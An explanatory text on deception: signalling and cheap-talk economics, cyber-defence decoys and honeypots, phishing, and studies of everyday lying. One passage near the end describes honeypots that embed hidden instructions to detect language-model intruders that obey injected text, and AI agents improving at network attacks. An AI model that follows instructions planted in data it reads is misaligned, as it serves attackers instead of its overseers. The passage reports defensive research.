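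Education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a less productive worker *y*, so he will not get it if *y* is greater than 1. It costs a more productive worker 0.5*y*, so he will get it if *y* is less than 2. At 1.2 years, for example, the more productive workers pay 0.6 to earn 1 more, and the others don't get the education because it would cost them 1.2. When *y* is between 1 and 2, the employers' rule turns out to be correct, and they have no reason to change it.

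Nobody is deceived here, but both groups end up worse off than they would without the signal. Employers would then pay everyone the average, 1.5. When the more productive workers get 1.2 years of education, they are left with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 after the cost of that education, and the others get 1. The more productive workers can't stop getting the education, because an employer who sees no degree will assume the applicant is less productive.

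A costly signal can fail when it no longer costs low-quality senders more than high-quality ones. If a less productive worker can buy a convincing false degree for 0.3, he gains 0.7, and employers soon learn nothing from degrees. An advertisement that costs every seller $10,000 distinguishes good products only if their sellers gain more from it than sellers of bad products do, for instance because satisfied customers come back.

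### Silence as bad news

Sometimes a seller can prove what he says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with the first models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A law against fraud brings a market closer to this condition because it punishes false statements of fact but usually not silence.

The outcome changes if every owner of the earlier cars, with qualities from 0 to 2, has a free inspection certificate that nobody can forge. If no owner shows it, buyers assume average quality, 1, and pay 1.5. An owner whose car is better than 1 can get more by showing the certificate, and does. Buyers then know that the cars without certificates on show are worse than 1, with an average of 0.5, and pay 0.75 for them. Owners of cars better than 0.5 therefore show their certificates too, and so on down to the worst car. Economists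 call this unravelling. Owners of the best cars act first, as in Akerlof's market, but they sell their cars at their true value instead of withdrawing them from sale.

If the certificate costs 0.3, the process stops early. An owner who buys one nets 1.5*x* − 0.3 from the sale, which is more than his car is worth to him only if *x* is above 0.6. Owners of cars below 0.6 don't buy certificates, and the market for those cars collapses as Akerlof's did, leaving 30% of all the cars unsold.

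Silence is also weaker evidence if some sellers have nothing to show. An owner may never have had his gearbox inspected, and buyers can't distinguish him from one who had it inspected and disliked the result. Finally, buyers must notice the silence. The man who paid a sound car's price because the seller didn't mention the gearbox should have asked why a seller with a sound gearbox would keep quiet about it. Unravelling protects only buyers who ask this question or who shop alongside enough others who do.

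### Goods that buyers can't judge afterwards

Someone who buys a lemon eventually finds out that it is defective. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) sorts goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers know what petrol is before they buy it, can inspect clothes in the shop, and find out how good a wine is by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced credence goods, whose necessity or quality the buyer can't judge even after buying. For example, a patient who has his appendix removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

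Such sellers usually both diagnose the problem and sell the fix. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), describes two worries for customers, which are paying for work that nobody did and receiving work they didn't need. Guarantees protect poorly against both because they help a customer whose car still doesn't run, and a car runs well after an unnecessary repair. Reputation also protects customers poorly, since a customer who never learns that a garage cheated him may recommend it to his friends.

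Prices can sometimes help. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage $20 and a major one costs it $100, and customers can see which one they got. If the garage charges $50 and $130, it earns $30 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. If it charges $160 for the major repair, it earns $60 on that one, twice as much as on the minor one, and will be tempted to recommend major repairs that customers don't need. If customers can't see which repair the garage did, equal profits don't help, because it can do the $20 repair and charge $130.

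A second opinion is another check, but the customer must pay for it, and the second garage may also want the job. Checking every diagnosis would cost more than the fraud it prevented, so the "optimal amount of fraud" in Darby and Karni's title can be greater than zero.

### Cheap talk between people who partly agree

Many statements in trade cost nothing to make and come with no guarantee or certificate. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much information such statements can convey. In their model, a better-informed sender makes a statement, and a receiver then takes an action that affects both.

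Suppose the sender is a mechanic and the receiver is a car owner. The car's condition, *x*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (worn out), and only the mechanic knows it. The owner decides how much work to order and wants the amount to equal *x*. The mechanic wants slightly more, *x* + 0.1, and this difference of 0.1 is the mechanic's bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount of work ordered and the amount they wanted.

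The mechanic can't credibly report the exact condition. If the owner took his numbers literally, the mechanic would add 0.1 to each. If she then subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on.

But he can credibly say either "minor" or "major". Suppose he says "minor" when *x* is below some boundary *a*, and "major" above it. The owner orders the average amount for the message she hears, which is *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. At the boundary itself the mechanic must like both orders equally well, so the amount he wants has to lie halfway between them:

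$$a+0.1=\frac12\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1+a}{2}\right)=\frac{a}{2}+0.25.$$

This gives *a* = 0.3. The owner orders 0.15 if the mechanic says "minor" and 0.65 if he says "major". A mechanic who finds a condition of 0.25 wants an order of 0.35. He would exaggerate a little if he could, but his only way to exaggerate is to say "major", which makes the order 0.3 too high. Saying "minor" makes it only 0.2 too low, so he tells the truth.

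Three messages can't work with this bias. The same reasoning applies at each boundary, so every range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1) times the bias is less than 1. With a bias of 0.01 the mechanic could use up to seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more he couldn't convey any information.

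Even the two crude messages help both of them a lot. The owner's average loss is 0.083 if she ignores the mechanic and 0.031 if she listens. The mechanic's average loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041. It would fall to 0.01 if he could commit to reporting the exact condition, so his temptation to exaggerate leaves him worse off.

The mechanic's advice is informative because mechanic and customer both want more work done on a worse car, so the customer may learn something from "you don't need new brakes yet". The coin hider and the guesser share no such interest, and neither do Akerlof's sellers and buyers. Every seller wants the highest price whatever the quality of his car, so a buyer can safely ignore a stranger's "it runs beautifully".

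The model also qualifies Sherwood's argument that negotiators would ignore statements that nobody guarantees. There is always an equilibrium in which they ignore such statements, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. But Zach and Abe both lose if a worthwhile sale falls through, so some of what they say about price could be informative even though neither guarantees it.

### Does competition reward deception?

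In all these models the buyers draw the right conclusions. They may end up with a lemon or an unnecessary repair, but they know the odds. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and another American economist, Robert Shiller, asked what happens when buyers make predictable mistakes. They answered that competition leads sellers to exploit those mistakes. If shoppers have a weakness from which a seller could profit, some seller soon will, and those who refuse to will lose business. Akerlof and Shiller called the result a phishing equilibrium, and argued that it follows from the same forces that make free markets supply what people want.

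Fraud need not make sellers rich. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* describes a hypothetical insect repellent that is too weak to affect insects. Customers who think it works waste all the money they spend on it. Competition between producers lowers the price until none of them profits from the fraud, and the customers' money is spent on making and selling a useless product.

Economists often object that competition also rewards honesty, and for many goods they are right. If customers are overpaying for a useless repellent, a rival can sell them one that works and prove it in a demonstration, and magazines and inspectors can earn a living by testing products. But exposing a trick isn't always profitable. Suppose every firm sells printers at $20 below cost and recovers the money on overpriced ink. A firm that explains this to customers teaches them to buy the cheap printer from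 its rivals and the ink elsewhere. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that, for this reason, such a trick can survive free competition. And if the product is a credence good, a rival may have no way to demonstrate that its own works better.

Another objection concerns what Akerlof and Shiller count as phishing. They include temptation, such as a bakery chain letting the smell of cinnamon buns drift through an airport. A traveller who buys a bun has no false belief about it. An economist who says he acted against his own interest has to decide what he really wanted, and critics think Akerlof and Shiller too often substitute their own judgement for the buyer's. The objection applies less to a fraudulent investment or a falsified credit rating, where the buyer would have refused if he had known the facts.

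The book's evidence is also mostly a collection of cases, from cigarettes to the financial crisis of 2008. As with Whaley's battles, an author who looks for successful deceptions will find them, and readers can't tell from the cases how many profitable tricks nobody tried or how many honest firms survived beside dishonest ones. The argument explains why a profitable deception can spread without any seller being unusually wicked, but not what share of sales involve deception. Researchers have had to measure that share market by market.

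## Decoys and impersonation in computer networks, from 1986

The owner of a computer network can record everything a visitor types, so defenders have been able to watch intruders fall for the defenders' deceptions, and later to test decoys in controlled experiments. Intruders also deceive, mostly by impersonating people their victims trust.

### Bait for one intruder

In August 1986 an accounting program at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California couldn't balance the books because an intruder had created an account without a billing address. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, the astronomer Clifford Stoll (1988) describes how the laboratory let the intruder stay and printed out his keystrokes. Over the next ten months the intruder attacked about 450 computers, most of them belonging to the military or defence contractors, and got into more than 30.

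Technicians traced the intruder to a German city, but he never stayed connected long enough for them to find his telephone. Stoll's group therefore wrote fictitious memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, a subject he had searched for. Only the files' owner and the system manager had permission to read them, so anyone else who opened them must have stolen a manager's privileges. The intruder read the files for more than an hour, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace.

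A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in those files, asking to join her mailing list. This showed that the intruder had passed the information on. He also regularly searched the laboratory's email for signs that anyone had noticed him. The staff discussed him only by telephone and planted several false messages to reassure him, so they controlled his main source of information about them.

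### Staged machines and false passwords

In January 1991 another intruder tried to make a computer at AT&T Bell Laboratories send him its password file. Bill Cheswick recounts in *An Evening with Berferd* that he sent a fake one. Anyone who deciphered its passwords would read "why are you wasting your time". A few days later the intruder tried to create an account for himself, and Cheswick began to imitate the computer by hand. He couldn't respond as fast as a machine, so he made the computer seem slow and badly run. When the intruder ordered it to delete all its files, Cheswick took it offline for a while and blamed a disk crash.

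Cheswick later moved him to a closed-off area of a real computer, which he called the Jail, but decided it wasn't worth the effort because it was hard to make convincing and never quite secure. He recommended a throwaway machine with real security holes and a separate machine to record the traffic. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteers that the American security specialist Lance Spitzner founded in 1999, built whole networks this way. It estimated in 2001 that a common type of Linux server, installed without extra protection, would last less than 72 hours on the internet before someone broke in.

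Fred Cohen's Deception Toolkit (1998) was a cheaper approach, free software that made an ordinary computer appear to have many well-known weaknesses. It could also announce, on a fixed network port, that the computer was using deception. Cohen hoped that attackers would learn to check for the announcement, and that eventually the announcement alone would deter many of them. But a defender without any decoys can make the same announcement just as easily. It is therefore what game theorists call cheap talk, and it deters attackers only as long as enough of the announcements are true.

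In 2013 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed using decoys to detect the theft of password files. Sites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover them by guessing. They suggested that a site store 20 passwords for each user, one real and 19 false ones called honeywords. A separate computer would keep a record of which is real and raise an alarm if anyone tried to log in with a honeyword. A thief who picked one of the 20 at random would have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

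The false passwords have to look like ones people would choose. Ding Wang and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple guessing method picked the real password on the first try about 29% to 33% of the time, not 5%. That is a serious weakness for a single account, but even at 33%, a thief who tries three accounts avoids the alarm only 3.6% of the time.

### Why any contact is suspicious

Intruders are hard to notice on real computers because those computers are busy. Cheswick's intruder attacked more than a hundred sites from the Jail, and only three noticed. Suppose a server handles 100,000 logins a month, ten of them by an intruder. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest login in a thousand raises about 109 alarms, and only nine of those, about 8%, are for the intruder's logins.

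A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it is a reason to investigate. If staff access it by mistake once in a month and an intruder touches it three times, three of the four alarms are real. The same applies to single files. In *Deception for Computer Security Defense*, Yuill developed honeyfiles, which are bait files fitted with alarms, much like Stoll's memos. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Document-Seeding Tactics Echo Decades-Old Hacker-Hunting Trick* describes an FBI programme that mixes decoy data into companies' files, partly so that thieves can't be sure what they are taking.

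The argument is weaker if honest people have a reason to touch the bait. Cheswick's fake services included "finger", a command for looking up users, and most of the dozen or so finger requests a day were legitimate. Some people who fetched the fake password file were only checking that file transfers worked.

Decoys also don't need to be numerous. Suppose a network has 20 real machines and 20 decoys that look alike, and an intruder probes three different machines at random. He avoids every decoy with probability

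$$\frac{20}{40}\times\frac{19}{39}\times\frac{18}{38}\approx 0.115,$$

or about 11.5%. If he probes six machines, the chance falls to 1%. With only five decoys among the 20 real machines, three probes still hit at least one decoy half the time.

### Six kinds of defensive deception

Pawlick and colleagues surveyed 24 articles from 2008 to 2018 that applied game theory to defensive deception, and sorted the methods into six types. Some of the methods protect people's privacy, and others protect networks.

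| Type | What the defender does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Adds random errors to data | Publishing slightly altered statistics so that nobody can work out one person's answers |
| Moving target defence | Keeps changing the system | Giving machines new network addresses before an intruder can use his map |
| Obfuscation | Buries real information among useless information | TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random search queries |
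| Mixing | Breaks the link between senders and receivers | Passing messages through servers that shuffle them |
| Honey-x | Sets up false targets | Honeypots, honeywords and bait files |
| Attacker engagement | Responds to an intruder over time | Cheswick's imitation of a slow computer |

Perturbation, moving targets, obfuscation and mixing mostly hide something true. Honey-x and attacker engagement rely more on showing something false, and the defender can lose the benefit if the intruder recognises the fake.

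### Disguising real machines as honeypots

A defender can disguise a honeypot as a real machine, or make a real machine look like a honeypot so that intruders leave it alone. In 2011 Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu modelled both disguises in a signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses what to show and a receiver acts on what it sees.

Suppose a network has 20 real machines and 20 honeypots, and the defender can give any machine either appearance at no cost. The intruder sees the appearance and either attacks or leaves. He gains 1 by attacking a real machine, loses 1/2 by attacking a honeypot because he exposes his methods, and gets nothing by leaving. If a share *r* of the machines with some appearance are real, attacking one of them earns, on average,

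$$r-\frac{1-r}{2},$$

which is positive if *r* is above 1/3. For simplicity, the defender only wants to keep him away from the real machines.

If all 40 machines look alike, half are real, so the intruder attacks them all. The defender might do better by making ten of the real machines look like honeypots. Only a third of the 30 machines that look like honeypots would then be real, so the intruder would have nothing to gain by attacking them. Only the other ten real machines would be exposed.

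But the defender would then want to disguise those ten as well. An intruder who expects this will attack the apparent honeypots, because half of them would be real. The partial disguise is therefore not an equilibrium. It could work if the defender committed to it and the intruder could see the commitment. Pawlick and colleagues call a game like this, where one player moves first and the other sees the move, a Stackelberg game. Without commitment, the defender in this example needs more honeypots. If 40 honeypots and 20 real machines all look alike, the intruder no longer gains by attacking.

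In Carroll and Grosu's model, the intruder can also test a machine before attacking, but testing reduces his payoff. With 20 real machines and 20 honeypots, attacking blindly earns him an average of 1/4 per machine, while testing first and attacking only the real machines earns 1/2 minus the reduction from testing. He will therefore test if that reduction is less than 1/4. A honeypot can still work even if a test would reveal it, as long as testing takes more from the intruder's payoff than it adds.

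### The Tularosa study

Experiments with professional attackers suggest that even crude decoys can be hard to recognise. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot in which three red teamers, people organisations hire to attack their own networks, attacked a working network four times, about six months apart.

At first the team knew nothing about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks. They attacked whatever looked most vulnerable, and when an attack failed they blamed their typing or their tools. The second time, they knew there were decoys. They became more cautious and switched to a different version of Windows, but still couldn't pick the decoys out. The third time, they were told there were decoys when there were none, and they confidently identified some real machines as fake. The last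 time, they had the decoy system's user guide. They avoided setting off alarms, but had to use slower and older methods.

The same three people took part each time, so they could learn from earlier rounds, and nobody attacked the network under ordinary conditions for comparison. The Tularosa study was meant to fix both problems. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) report in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* that 139 testers took part, and they analysed data from 123 of them. Each tester spent a day attacking an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which responded to scans like real machines but resisted every attack. They also warned about half the testers that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

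The next table gives averages per tester. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had left several machines open to it.

| Decoys | Warning | Testers | Successful attacks, by the testers' own reports | EternalBlue alarms on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

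With decoys present, every tester set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Testers also sent 25% less data to the real machines than testers did on a network without decoys. Half the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy, about what random choice would produce. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. He wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

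Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys impede attackers and may work better when attackers know about them. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, though part of the effect may come from having twice as many machines to search. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges this but argues that extra targets are part of how decoys work. She also cites another controlled experiment, the Moonraker study, in which significantly fewer participants completed their task when the researchers used deception.

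The evidence about warnings is less clear. Warned testers attacked twice as many decoys as unwarned testers did (3.4 against 1.7) and set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21, perhaps because they were looking for deception. But only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned testers. The researchers take this as a sign that warned testers made less progress, but it could also mean that some correctly suspected the decoys. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although one tester who was warned but faced no decoys complained that the network "was filled with deception".

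The statistics also have problems. To save space, the researchers left out comparisons that weren't significant, so readers can't tell how many tests they ran. In their discussion, they call the drop in stolen files significant, but the result narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.055). For attempts to use a stolen administrator account, they report a p-value of 0.0034, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.034.

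The testers had one day for work that often takes a week or more. No live defenders were watching, and the testers faced no consequences for being detected. Criminals with more time and more to lose might be more careful.

### Cost, detection and liability

Stoll's trace took nearly a year. Cheswick hoped his intruder would spend more time on the deception than Cheswick himself did, and admitted that in the long run the intruder won. Ferguson-Walter agrees that realistic honeypots cost too much for many organisations. She recommends simple decoys and false data instead, which are much cheaper and still raise an alarm.

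The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried to find out how deception works outside the laboratory. Elizabeth Greenberg reported its call for evidence on tripwires, honeypots and "breadcrumbs", which are false clues that lead intruders to a trap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the trials involved 121 British organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC found that it is hard to measure what deception achieves and that suppliers use terms inconsistently. Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right* quotes the NCSC's warning that badly configured tools can miss threats, create false confidence or even give attackers a way in.

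The NCSC nevertheless saw a strong case for wider use. *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025) adds that most organisations preferred to keep their decoys secret, despite evidence that disclosing them can disrupt attackers. In the Tularosa pilot, knowing that there were decoys made the attackers more cautious but didn't help them identify the decoys. The user guide, however, let them avoid the alarms. An organisation might therefore do best to disclose that it uses decoys but not how they work.

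A more realistic honeypot is harder for an intruder to detect but easier to misuse. Stoll asked whether the laboratory was legally responsible for damage the intruder did elsewhere while the staff watched, but argued that closing the account would hardly have kept him off other networks. The staff could also disconnect him if he began to delete files, or add noise to the line when he reached sensitive ones. Cheswick's managers were less comfortable and had him shut the Jail. Decoys like those in the Tularosa study avoid most of this risk because nobody can break into them and use them to attack others.

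Defenders sometimes worry about entrapment too. In American law, entrapment is a defence for people whom government officials induce to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. A company that leaves a fake server on its own network isn't a government official and hasn't induced anyone to break in.

### Honeypots for automated intruders

Language models, programs trained to produce text, can now do the work that Cheswick did by hand. Muris Sladić and colleagues (2025) built VelLMes, a system in which a language model responds to an intruder's commands as a real computer would. In a test with 89 human attackers, about 30% of those who faced the language model thought they were on a real system.

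Other honeypots are designed to detect language models among the intruders. Palisade Research, an American non-profit organisation, added hidden instructions to an ordinary honeypot's responses. A language model may follow such instructions, while a person would probably ignore them and a simple script couldn't act on them. The researchers also measured response times, because a language model reads and responds faster than a person. In a trial of about three months, reported in early 2025, they recorded 8.1 million attack attempts, eight of which might have come from language models.

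That count may be too low if some models ignored the instructions, and it is probably out of date. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that artificial agents are rapidly getting better at realistic attacks. It isn't clear that the Tularosa results apply to them. An agent can test thousands of machines without getting tired or frustrated, so wasting its time with a decoy hinders it less. But any contact with a decoy sets off its alarm, so the alarm still works if the agent can't recognise the decoy beforehand.

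### Phishing and impersonation

Attackers hide false messages among many honest ones, whereas a honeypot's owner makes sure that it has no honest visitors. In phishing, attackers impersonate a trusted person or organisation, usually by email, to obtain a password or get the target to open a harmful file. They may copy a company's login page or write in the name of its technical staff. Employees can't refuse every message that appears to come from these sources, because most are genuine.

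In business email compromise, the attacker impersonates a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Between 2013 and 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company under the name of a real Taiwanese hardware supplier and used false invoices to obtain more than $120 million from Google and Facebook. The FBI's complaint centre recorded 21,442 cases of business email compromise in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per case. These figures exclude victims who did not complain.

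A phone call to a known number is a good defence against impersonation, because the attacker doesn't control that channel. Replying to a suspicious email, or calling a number in it, just reaches the attacker. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected a message about a secret payment, but then joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues. All of them were fakes from the same source, so they gave him no independent confirmation of the request. He paid out about $25 million.

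Many companies send employees simulated phishing emails and show training material to those who click. Grant Ho and colleagues tested this practice with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Failure rates ranged from under 2% for a message about an email password to about 31% for one about a change in holiday policy. Employees who received training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. Most spent a minute or less on the training page. People who completed interactive training did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

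A difference that small hardly protects an organisation. If an attacker writes to 20 employees who each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each employee's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

Two other large trials found little benefit from training. Rozema and Davis (2025) tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Click rates rose from 7% for easy messages to 15% for hard ones, but training had no significant effect. In an earlier 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) found that the usual training could make people more likely to click. They suggested that employees may have felt safer because their company was training them.

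Lain and colleagues had more success with warnings on suspicious emails and with a button for reporting them. If a few employees report a false message quickly, security staff can remove it from the other inboxes, so an organisation doesn't need every employee to recognise it.

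## How often people lie and how often they are caught, from 1996

Ordinary lies are hard to count because when one succeeds, often only the liar knows about it. Researchers have therefore asked people to count their own lies, or designed experiments that show roughly how many people in a group lied, but not who. Fake phishing emails are easier to measure because the company that sends them to its staff knows who clicked.

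### A week of lies

For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 students and 70 other adults to keep a diary for a week. The participants noted every conversation of ten minutes or more, and every time they intentionally tried to mislead someone, however trivial the matter. The only exception was answering "fine" to "How are you?" Participants chose their own identification numbers, and anyone too embarrassed to describe a lie could write "rather not say".

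The students recorded 1,058 lies, an average of 1.96 a day each, and the other adults recorded 477, or 0.97 a day. Students lied in about one in three conversations and the other adults in one in five. Only seven of the 147 participants recorded no lies that week.

Most of the lies were small. One participant told someone their muffins were the best ever, and another claimed that their father was an ambassador. About 46% of the students' lies served the liar, and 26% were meant to help someone else. People often pretended to like something more than they did, but rarely pretended to like it less. They also preferred to lie from a distance. Among the adults outside the university, telephone calls made up 28% of the conversations with lies and 9% of those without.

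### Why the average misleads

These results led to the often repeated claim that people tell one or two lies a day. Serota, Levine and Boster tested this claim in *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010). In an online survey, they asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, placing the question among others about cat litter and water softeners.

Respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, much as in the diaries. But that average describes few of them, since 59.9% reported no lies and 5.3% told half of all the lies. Without those 53 people, the average falls to about 0.87. A few respondents reported more than ten lies in one day, and the most prolific liar reported 53 lies.

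A survey of a single day can also make people seem more honest than they are. Someone who lies once a week will appear honest on six days out of seven, and 95% of the diary participants told at least one lie in their week. Some of the apparently prolific liars, meanwhile, may just have lied more than usual that day. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) therefore had about 630 people record their lies for three months. They collected 116,336 lies, according to HealthDay, and the top 1% of participants told more than 15 a day throughout, so prolific liars do exist. Kashy and DePaulo (1996) reported in *Who Lies?* that people who lied more in the original diary study were also more manipulative, more sociable and more concerned with how they appeared to others.

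All these figures depend on people being honest about their lying. The wording of the question probably matters too. The British Psychological Society reports that only 24.4% of people in a British survey said they told no lies on a typical day, but asking about a typical day isn't the same as asking about the last 24 hours. Serota and Levine (2014) defend self-reports by citing an experiment in which people's answers agreed with other measures of their lying, but its die-rolling test had only 51 participants, so the support is limited.

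### The liar's gain and the victim's loss

In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy gave people a reason to lie and recorded whether they did. He paired a sender with a receiver, who chose between two options, A and B. A always paid the receiver more and B always paid the sender more, but only the sender ever knew the payoffs. Before the receiver chose, the sender sent a message saying which option would earn the receiver more, so naming B was a lie.

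Most receivers (78%) followed the message. In theory, cheap talk between people with opposed interests conveys no information, but these receivers didn't know that their interests were opposed. Gneezy tried three sets of payoffs, with 75 pairs of players for each. He also asked other people to choose between A and B directly, with no message.

| What the sender gains from B | What the receiver loses from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
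|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied more when they had more to gain and less when the other player had more to lose. They were also much more willing to take money outright than to lie for it. When they stood to gain $10 and the other player stood to lose $10, nine in ten took the money if they could simply choose to, but only about half lied to get it.

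Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik pointed out in 2009 that the last two columns are roughly in proportion. The share who lied is about 55%, 40% and 58% of the share who wanted B. With samples of this size, the differences between those percentages could be due to chance. The data fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result of lying. On that account, the victim's loss would affect whether people want the money, but not how they feel about lying for it.

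### Estimating lies that nobody can prove

Gneezy knew who had lied, and his participants may have suspected that he did. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) removed that concern by having students in Zurich roll a die where nobody else could see it. They paid the students according to the number they reported, from 1 franc for a one to 5 francs for a five, and nothing for a six. The students could roll as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted.

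No single report proves anything, because anyone can roll a five. But if all 389 first-time participants had been honest, about 65 of them would have reported each number. They actually reported these:

| Payoff reported, in francs | People |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 106 |
| 5 | 136 |

In total, 242 people reported 4 or 5 francs, but honest reports would have produced about 130. So roughly 112 people, or 29% of all participants, must have lied. The true number may be higher, because someone who rolled a six and reported 2 francs can fill the gap left among the 2-franc reports by someone who rolled a two and reported 5.

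We can estimate the number of honest people from how many reported 0. A person who always tells the truth has a one in six chance of rolling a six and reporting 0. If nobody who rolled a better number reported 0, the 25 zeros imply at most 25 × 6 = 150 honest people, or 39%.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the number of people who would report a five whatever they rolled. There were about 71 more fives than expected. A sixth of these liars will have rolled a five anyway, so the excess comes from the other five sixths, and the total number of liars of this kind is 71 × 6/5, or about 85 people (22%).

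The remaining 150 or so did something in between. Many of them must have lied by reporting 4 francs, one less than the maximum. But multiplying by six also multiplies the effect of chance, so the estimate that 39% of people were honest could easily have come out anywhere between about 25% and 55%.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On its common scale, 0 is the average pay of an honest group and 1 is the pay if everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top prize is $1 and honest people would average 50 cents, participants took home about 62 cents. The students in Zurich were less honest than most, scoring about 0.41 by the counts in the table.

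Larger prizes made almost no difference, even when people could gain $50 by lying. The evidence on whether people lie more with practice is mixed. In Zurich, 111 people took part a second time, and the share reporting 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. Across all the studies, however, people who reported repeatedly claimed slightly less. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who cheated in these tasks were more likely to cheat outside the laboratory.

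### Why people don't lie more

Economists used to assume that people lie whenever they gain from it and nobody can catch them. Alternatively, people may dislike lying itself, want to appear honest, or care about the victim. A simple dislike of lying doesn't easily explain partial lies. Someone willing to report a six as a four to earn 4 francs would generally also report a four as a five to earn 5, so fours shouldn't be reported more often than chance predicts.

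A wish to appear honest explains partial lies better. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, and 25 of them did not expect more fours than chance would produce. Reporting a four therefore looked like a safe way to hide a lie. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, assume that people dislike being seen as cheats, in proportion to the amount they seem to have cheated by. This assumption is enough to produce honest people, partial liars and full liars in the same group.

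Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate these explanations. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn a winning ball. When the share of winning balls rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying can't explain this by itself, because the lie is the same in both cases. A dislike of being suspected can, because a claim to have won is less suspicious when winning is more common. For example, if a third of the losers claim to have won, 30 of the 40 claims are false when 10 out of 100 people win, but only 13 of 73 are false when 60 win.

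In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check it afterwards. People lied less, even though they were anonymous. Nobody reported a worse draw than they had, but later work found that some people do this to look honest when little money is at stake. Abeler and colleagues also led some participants to expect more dishonesty from others. This did not change what they reported, which is evidence against the idea that people lie because they think everyone does.

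Wanting to look honest can't be the whole explanation either. If people cared only about looking honest, they would tend to settle on the same report, and they never did. In the two models that passed all the tests, people want both to be honest and to seem honest.

The evidence on concern for the victim is less consistent. When the money came from another student instead of the experimenter, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi saw only a small shift towards lower reports, which could be chance. Nearly a dozen later studies with such victims found much the same results as studies without them. Gneezy's senders lied less when the receiver stood to lose more, but the receiver's loss was then ten times the sender's gain. In the die roll, the victim lost only what the liar gained, at most 5 francs.

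*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) adds a more practical motive: people tell the truth because they mistakenly believe it is more persuasive than a lie.

### The signature at the top of the form

If people want to think of themselves as honest, a reminder at the right moment might make them behave honestly. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people lied less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Two of their three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, an American car insurer reportedly sent out both versions of a form that asked for odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top seemed to have driven about 10% more, which suggested they were hiding less of their mileage. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

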